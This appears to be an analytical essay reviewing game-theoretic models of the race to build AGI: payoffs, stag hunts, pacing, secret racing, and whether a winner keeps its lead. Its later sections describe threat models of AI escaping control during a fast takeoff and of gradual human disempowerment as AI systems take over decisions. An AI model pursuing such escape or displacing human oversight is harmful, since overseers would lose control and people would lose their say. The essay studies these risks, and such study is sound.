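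For example, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that doom is worth −100 to every firm. If there are few firms and the risk of doom is 40%, winning is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If there are ten firms and the risk is 60%, winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the other nine continue just as recklessly can expect −60. If it stays, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning (−20) and a nine-in-ten chance of losing (−60), which averages −56, so it keeps racing.

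When every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on capabilities.

The main weakness is that each firm decides only once, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out is also true of the Oxford model. Real companies watch one another for years, so one could slow down for a month to see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. Firms that decide only once cannot make such an offer or carry out such a threat. The comparison between few and many firms also holds the industry's total resources constant, whereas a new competitor usually brings its own money.

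Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that adding competitors makes each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may put less effort into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

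The labs in Gan's model have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy what the others own. Gan removes these causes one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, and the rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger. If the danger is moderate, with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, competition accounts for only 44%.

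### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

It seems obvious that owners would slow down if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. The players are two states, such as the United States and China, and each chooses when to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intended, and yields a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The leader also pays an investment *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs are:

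- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of alignment is 0.3, the investment is 10, and the winner takes everything, so *S* = 0. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the leader can expect 30 − 140 − 10 = −120 and the follower can expect −140. Both lose, but the leader loses 20 less. If a catastrophe means a loss of 2,000, the leader can expect −1,380 and the follower −1,400, so the difference is still 20.

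The difference between the two payoffs doesn't depend on *D*, because (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both and cancels. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Only (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I* is left, so a state choosing between leading and following can ignore how bad the catastrophe would be.

In Tan's model, a state would rather lead than follow if the value of the prize, *V*, is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is about 33 in the example. But deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 500 when *D* is 200. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, because states in it deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. The example's prize of 100 falls well within this range.

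The suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because a higher *D* raises the upper threshold but not the lower one. When *D* is 2,000, the region extends from 33 to 4,700. With a prize of 600, the leader can expect to gain 30 when *D* is 200, so deployment makes sense. When *D* is 2,000, the leader can expect to lose 1,230 and deploys anyway. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more of the states' deployments bad bets, but it doesn't make states keener to deploy.

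Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If neither side in a nuclear standoff attacks, both survive, so the side that waits gets a payoff of roughly zero. The harm from a failed first strike then counts only against attacking, so it does not cancel out when the attacker compares the two choices. With the same numbers, an attacker would need a prize of more than 500, and the worse the war, the larger the prize would have to be. In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but states might build AGI at those odds because they would suffer from the explosion even if a rival built it.

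Tan's conclusion applies to the size of the catastrophe but not to its probability. If the chance of alignment falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected prize falls to 5, which is less than the investment of 10, so a state would rather follow than lead. A state that had already spent the money would deploy at any chance of alignment above zero.

This matters for Tan's prediction that warning shots, meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, would have little effect on the competitors. Tan expects them to learn from such a disaster that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* cancels. An exception would be a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs. Many people hope that a warning shot would frighten the competitors into cooperating, as the accident at Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. It could deter them if they learned from it that alignment is harder than they had thought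 and had not yet made the investment, because that lesson would lower *π*, which does not cancel.

A warning shot could speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state puts the chance of alignment at 0.3 for its own AGI and 0.2 for its rival's. Its advantage from leading then rises from 40 to 220 as *D* rises from 200 to 2,000. Tan calls the part of this advantage that comes from the difference in perceived safety the "saviour premium". It expresses the custodial claim mathematically, and it makes owners more eager to go first the more frightened they are.

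The weakest assumption in Tan's basic model is that holding back does nothing to reduce the risk (*q₁* = *q₀* in the decision rule). The cancellation fails as soon as the two risks differ. Suppose holding back raises the chance of alignment by one percentage point, to 0.31. When *D* is 2,000, the follower then expects −1,380, the same as the leader. With any larger *D*, following is better. For an owner who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction, even a very small gain in safety could therefore be a good reason to hold back.

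Tan's account of safety research suggests that such a gain is easy to get. In it, the chance of alignment is 1 − e<sup>−*λτ*</sup>, where *τ* is the time spent on safety research, *λ* is the speed of learning and e is the mathematical constant rather than enmity. If the first year of research brings the chance to 0.3, a second year brings it to 0.51, and an extra percentage point at that point takes about two weeks. A state that held back and so delayed the first deployment by two weeks would gain the whole percentage point. The equations leave this out because in them the rival deploys at the same moment, with the same *π*.

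They also leave out the possibility that neither state deploys. In a RAND model, cooperation can be stable. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side must assume the other will keep accelerating. This repeats premise 2, that a rival will build advanced AI anyway. If that premise is wrong, the leader's −120 should be compared with the zero that both states would get by waiting.

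### Why abstaining offers no protection

In all three models, a disaster harms every competitor and bystander, whoever caused it, so an owner who stays out of the race suffers anyway. Tan says this explicitly, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues build it into their payoffs by giving a team nothing if a rival's AI causes a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the disaster in their model as existential and as destroying all the value of the AI.

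Changing one assumption in the Oxford model lowers the risk of disaster. Suppose that a rival's disaster spares the losing team and leaves it with something worth *u*. Losing to a reckless rival is then less bad, and the equilibrium level of safety becomes (*µ*/*n* + *u*)/(*e* + *u*). With *µ* = *e* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 33% for two teams that don't know their capabilities, and from 80% to 53% for five. The teams still race because they want the prize, but they take more care.

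The assumption of a shared catastrophe is reasonable for an AI that nobody can stop, but not for most accidents an AI company might cause. If a company's model leaks its customers' data or deletes their files, the company pays compensation and its competitors gain customers. Owners therefore have commercial reasons to prevent such accidents, even during a race.

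## Models in which fear of a shared disaster restrains the owners

If both of Tan's states could hold back from deploying AGI, then with the same numbers each might prefer to hold back as long as the other did.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think nobody can stop the race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, quotes one of them, the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. A side that waits therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

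The post uses a small model in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets zero. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first and winning. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*.

Against a rival that pauses, building has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is positive only if

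*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly where Ash puts it. If losing control is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, the payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold are:

| Payoff to you | Both pause | Only you build | Only you pause | Both build |
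|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 5% (prisoner's dilemma) | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| Risk of 20% (stag hunt) | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 |

At a risk of 5%, building is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, an owner's payoff is 0 if both sides pause and −1 if it builds while the rival pauses, so neither side has a reason to break a mutual pause. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a side that pauses alone gets −2.60 instead of −1.80. Whether an owner is compelled to race therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, and in this example pausing is better if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause.

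The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because dreading life under a rival's AI gives an owner no extra reason to build while the rival is pausing. The dread does mean that the owner must be more confident that the rival will pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the owner in the example needs to be 62% sure of this instead of 44%. Katzke and Futerman (2025) therefore call the race a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

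Fear restrains the owners only if both also think the risk is high enough. Suppose one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The second owner is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the first does, so the first owner's best choice is to build too. A single powerful sceptic can keep everybody racing, however frightened the others are.

Two of the post's assumptions are doubtful, and they err in opposite directions. Pausing may harm an owner, for instance by making them miss a cure for ageing, though the post assumes it does not. If that harm is as large as the gain from winning, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 20%. The post also counts only the danger from the winner's AI. Its author adds in a comment that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, mutual racing may stop being an equilibrium at high risks. In the example, that happens if a second builder raises the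 risk from 20% to more than 29%, because joining the race then does an owner more harm than losing it would.

### Two states that could hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, make the less hopeful assumption that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and the only question is how carefully. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting risk mitigation. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from anything from misuse to loss of control or war.

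Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It is therefore tempting only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Since coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, the expected gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and any shared loss above 16 makes mutual restraint stable. If accelerating improved the odds by only five percentage points, a shared loss above 4 would be enough. A huge prize is therefore not enough to make racing worthwhile unless accelerating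 also improves a country's chance of winning it.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose a round is a year, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any year, and *c* is 10, which is too low to prevent racing in the one-off game. Each country earns 5 a year if both keep to the baseline and 3 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 7. The formulas then give these values:

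| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 105 |
| Accelerate against a rival that never responds | 129 |
| Accelerate against a rival that accelerates from the next year on | 82 |

The threat of retaliation restrains the owners when fear of disaster alone does not. Under this strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, each owner cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The threat works only if there is time left to retaliate, so with these numbers, restraint breaks down once the chance that AGI will arrive within the year exceeds about 60%.

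The model has some odd features. The countries' speed affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. One reckless country causes as much danger as two, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks alike, which they acknowledge may be untrue. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, is less encouraging about repeated play. In Root's models of the United States and China, it intensifies the rivalry, but adding cumulative existential risk could make cooperation possible.

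*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for one state being ahead of the other, which the RAND report does not. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. If the two states are equal and ability largely decides the contest, pausing while the other races lowers a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

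What matters most is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The equations in the paper's appendix give these ranges for equal states:

| | Only racing is stable | Both racing and pausing are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
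| Loser keeps 30% of the value | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

If the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause in a winner-takes-all contest once *C* exceeds 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard has little to lose and keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those values the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls subversion. Above 3.6 both pause, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, although between equals it would remain one up to 8.9. A clear lead can therefore make restraint more secure, provided the laggard also fears disaster.

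These thresholds are too low for a genuine ban, because a state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race. The frontrunner with the 88% chance of winning keeps a 62% chance even if it pauses alone. The states are therefore choosing between fast, risky development and slow, safe development. In the LessWrong model, where a mutual pause means that nobody wins anything, a 15% risk produces a stag hunt only if losing control is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times here.

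### Firms that can change speed at any time

Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the way companies work. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, and raises the level of capability that is safe to have. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below this level. Above it, the firms share a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm moves further above the safe level. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

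Each unit of a firm's own progress multiplies its profits by e<sup>*α*</sup>, and each unit of its rival's progress divides them by e<sup>*β*</sup>. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms get richer when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

The firms can either race forever or pace, which means moving along the safety line together at speed *g* and running no risk. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it slows down and waits while the other races to catch up.

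The hazard may rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the safety line, worth as much as the actual one. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where 1 − *g* is how much faster both firms advance by racing than by pacing, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which joint progress increases their profits. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, both firms earn more from racing, even allowing for disaster, and they cannot sustain pacing.

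The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose a leader on the safety line faces a rival that will always race. By slowing down, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids all danger until the rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above the cutoff, even this brief period of safety is worth the lost growth, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. This range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

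With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which one firm has a small lead and is on the safety line. The model gives the leader these payoffs, per unit of its initial profit flow:

| What the leader does | What happens when the rival catches up | Payoff to the leader |
|---|---|---|
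| Races at once | The rival never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | Both pace | 0.3699 |

A leader that expects no cooperation does slightly better by racing. Slowing down loses it 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains it 0.025 if the rival reciprocates, so a 17% chance of reciprocity is enough to make slowing down the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small amount of distrust can trap an owner in a race.

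The most worrying case may be a technology that looks fairly safe. With a constant hazard of 0.4, below the lower cutoff, the firms race and have a 33% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Each unit of time is a good gamble for their profits, even though disaster is eventually certain if they never stop.

Faster safety work favours pacing because it leaves less speed to gain by racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same *α* and *β*, firms cannot sustain pacing if safety advances at less than 0.1. Both outcomes are possible between 0.1 and 0.55, and above 0.55 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The effect can be weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the safety line. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the firms move away from the line so slowly that the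 danger takes a long time to build up.

Patience makes pacing more likely for a similar reason. When the hazard rises during a race, most of the danger is in the future, and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives it little weight. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

Pacing also has to start before the frontier is too far above the safety line. Beyond a certain distance, the firms prefer to race because pacing would require them to stand still for a long time, giving up growth while their existing models continued to put them at risk.

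Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only as the loss of their business. Owners who also mind dying, or killing other people, would find pacing easier to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Real companies decide how much to spend on safety, and in the Oxford model competition leads teams to neglect it. A race could therefore lower *g* and make a return to pacing harder.

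### What firms cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm can see exactly what the other has built, but real companies use AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, during which a new AI model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer lag allows a larger lead.

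With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, a firm that paces honestly earns 0.400. A firm that races secretly earns 0.372 if the lag before discovery is 0.2 units of time and 0.410 if it is 1 unit. Firms keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises this limit to about 1.41, because a patient firm cares more about the race that follows discovery. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, secrecy doesn't matter, because firms would rather pace than race. The analysis may overstate the temptation to race secretly, since a dangerous AI system can cause harm inside a laboratory before its release.

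*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the opposite problem, in which a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out. In this model, a firm that stops can never start again. If rivals see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, they stop at a definite point once the danger outweighs the profit from continuing. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time before its rival also stops.

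Firms may also suspect that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In one example, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, news that a firm has stopped takes two units to reach its rival, and firms value the distant future highly. The formulas imply that a firm should stop first if it is at least 17% sure that its rival is rational. If it is less than 9% sure of this, every equilibrium ends in disaster. These thresholds are low because survival is worth far more to the firms than the profits of a short race, and they would be higher for firms that valued the future less.

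Faster news can even prevent cooperation. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see, and if both firms wait, neither stops. With trust at about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together as long as news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average. With faster news they can't, and cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6.

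A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to discover the breach and respond. In the paper's main example, the agreement is sustainable for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would be sustainable for almost 32 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, it would be unsustainable from the start.

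### Why these results differ from Tan's

In Tan's example, a state can expect a payoff of −120 if it deploys and −140 if it lets its rival deploy. If both states could instead wait and get zero, each would prefer to wait if the other waits and deploy if the other deploys, which would make the game a stag hunt.

If deploying AGI requires no investment and the winner takes everything, the upper edge of Tan's suicide region is where the risk equals *W*/(*W* + *D*). In the region where Tan finds that states deploy AGI at an expected loss, the LessWrong post finds that a mutual pause would be stable. The two families of models use the same algebra here but differ on what each owner can expect of the other.

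| Model | Does one owner's restraint lower the danger? | Can both hold back? | Can they change course later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | No | No | No |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Only if the rival also pauses | Yes | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Only if the rival also holds back | Yes | Yes, in the repeated version |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes, because the careful state may win | Yes | No |
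| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if that owner is ahead | Yes | Yes, at any time |

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because the danger is the same whichever state deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes everybody safer until its rival catches up. But if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other keeps advancing and the danger is unchanged, as Tan assumes. A single American company with several close rivals is nearly in that position today. The United States as a whole is months ahead of China and has far more computing power, so it could lower the danger considerably by pausing. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and 27% if both pause. These figures rest on assumed risks, but almost all of the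 reduction comes from the leader's own pause. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because the leader would give up its advantage by pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh's results also count against Tan's assumption that a rival will keep accelerating once a race has begun, since their firms can slow down mid-race if they are not too far above the safety line. This requires a rival that will notice and respond, and some evidence suggests that the leading companies would. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but the remarks were not commitments, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The models also have only two players, who agree about the danger, whereas the real race has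 more players, some of whom deny that the danger exists.

Tan's game ends when somebody deploys AGI, so the owners have no later round in which to reward restraint or punish a breach. Competition today is much more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies release a new model every few months, watch what their rivals do and can withdraw a model that proves dangerous. That would change if one system gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or escaped, before anyone could respond. Owners who expect such a system soon have less reason to fear retaliation, as in the repeated RAND game, where restraint collapses when AGI is close. The best time to start pacing is therefore while the owners still expect later rounds in which rivals can respond.

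## Whether winning the race makes anyone a lasting owner

In the models above, the player that finishes first with a safe AI collects the prize and keeps it, but a real winner might not. Premise 1 of the owner's argument is that whoever leads when AI surpasses human ability will own what follows. This premise fails if rivals catch up with the winner, if people lose control of what the winner has built, or if nobody honours the winner's claims on it.

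### The case for a permanent lead

People who accept premise 1 usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. They expect AI to take over most of the work of AI researchers and then help build still better AI, in a feedback loop that produces an "intelligence explosion". Huge numbers of AI workers would speed up the economy and scientific research, and whoever controls them would turn the new wealth and technology into military power.

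Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a June 2024 essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He also presented racing as a safety measure. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

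The argument depends on AI greatly speeding up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a century's worth of progress in a decade likely unless people agree to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead over a rival would equal five years of ordinary progress.

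Some analysts fear that the country leading the AI race could find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the rival could thwart these attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

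### Why rivals might catch up

Most inventors of important technologies have not dominated anybody. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes this point with electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates made fortunes from computers, but the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. If AI is like these technologies, the winner will make a lot of money, and coming second will not be a disaster.

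Alexander contrasts nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because there was no slightly weaker version that destroyed half a city. When it built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were a little easier to detect. He thinks AI is usually like stealth bombers, since a country two years behind would still have a less capable AI.

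Unlike electricity and cars, AI might improve itself, and Alexander makes an exception for the case where it does so extremely fast. In such a "fast takeoff", a country six months ahead in the evening could have fusion power and starships by the next morning. But he thinks nobody would still control an AI that had changed so much overnight, because its makers would have no chance to correct one version before the next arrived. The race would therefore have a decisive winner mainly in the case where people are least likely to keep control of AI.

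Owners will overestimate the prize if they overlook that winning matters most when people are least likely to keep control. Suppose a fast takeoff and a slow one are equally likely. After a fast one, winning is worth 1 more than losing, but people keep control only 10% of the time. After a slow one, people keep control 70% of the time, but winning is worth only 0.1 more than losing. Multiplying the average chance of control (40%) by the average gain from winning (0.55) gives 0.22, but calculating the two cases separately gives only 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.085.

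Much of the dispute concerns speeds between these extremes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might give its owner dominance over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. In that case, the winner would dominate its rivals only if it had a long lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can easily build a lasting lead. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing gains, which would slow the leader while followers learn from its models. AI that discovers better algorithms could reverse this, at least for a while. Even then, turning advanced software into military strength may require large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been slower.

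A rival could also steal the lead. Security experts rate AI developers on a five-level scale, and a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level 2 or 3 and thought they could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, would gain in a day what had taken the leader years. The thief would still need the skill to improve the model and the chips to run it, so China, which is short of computing power, might get less out of a stolen model than its American owner did. A rival that could not steal the model might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that these arguments are not conclusive, because AI might also help companies defend themselves.

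Rendall and colleagues find several doubtful assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety regime, or disarm it without suffering unacceptable damage. But nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so the two sides are likely to judge the balance of power differently, and a government that doesn't believe it is behind is hard to intimidate. The winner would also have to care about safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take over at home.

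A country that is six months ahead and spends six months on alignment work is no longer ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works only if the lead is long enough for the country to make its AI safe and still dominate everyone else afterwards.

Aguirre points out that the winner of an AI race must stop the other racers, or they will soon have the same technology. He says a race can end in four ways: agreement or outside force stops it, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time, or one wins and stops the rest. Only the last leaves a single owner in charge, and Aguirre thinks that stopping the rest would probably mean war. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The winner would then have to police the world's computers indefinitely.

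### What happens to the game when the prize shrinks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their case against racing with a set of payoffs that they revise three times:

| Payoff to you | Both hold back | Only you race | Only you hold back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
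| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Making a mutual race less attractive does not change that, because 1 is still better than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone.

The third row reflects the doubts about whether a lead would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but this is true only in a narrow sense. A country that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 whether or not it races, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. If there is any chance that the rival will race, though, racing is still better.

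Only the bottom row is a stag hunt, because cooperation is worth more there. Holding back is then better for a country that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. If racing alone were still worth 4 instead of 3, that likelihood would have to be more than one-half. Doubts about the prize therefore reduce the trust a country needs in this example, but they don't stop the race by themselves. They would do so only if they made winning alone worth less than a mutual halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the numbers only rank preferences, so these thresholds illustrate the logic and don't measure how much trust the United States and China need.

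### How owners could hand over control

Even an owner whose rivals never catch up could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through a series of sensible business decisions, without any AI plotting against people. It argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. Payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%, so people do most of the work and decide what most of it is for. AI that works better and more cheaply than people removes the need for them.

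Competition also pushes owners to give up control. Suppose the directors of a shipping company insist on approving every new route, while a rival lets its AI open and close routes by the hour. The rival wins the customers, and the directors must either stop approving each route or watch the company shrink. Companies can also copy AI workers, run them all night and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. When people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer learn it, so in time hardly anyone can check the AI's decisions.

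An owner who hands over control in this way faces much the same problem as one who races. Both would prefer that everyone kept humans in control, but an owner who does so alone loses out to competitors who don't.

The owner still has legal title and may be richer than before. In *relative disempowerment*, the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep considerable wealth while AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and a growing share of the economy serves purposes that mean nothing to people. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

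A relatively disempowered shareholder could still be a long-term owner if somebody enforced their claim on what the AI produced. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to change as well. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to do what its citizens want, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape its policies. So the state, which would have to enforce the shareholder's claim, might drift out of human control along with the economy.

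Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that they will still own the capital, and that the owners of capital will receive all the income if AI systems earn nothing. If AI systems do earn wages, their numbers can grow so fast that pay falls to about the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. He also argues that competition does not push anyone to give property to AI, because an owner can compete just as well by letting unsupervised AI systems earn as much as possible for the owner.

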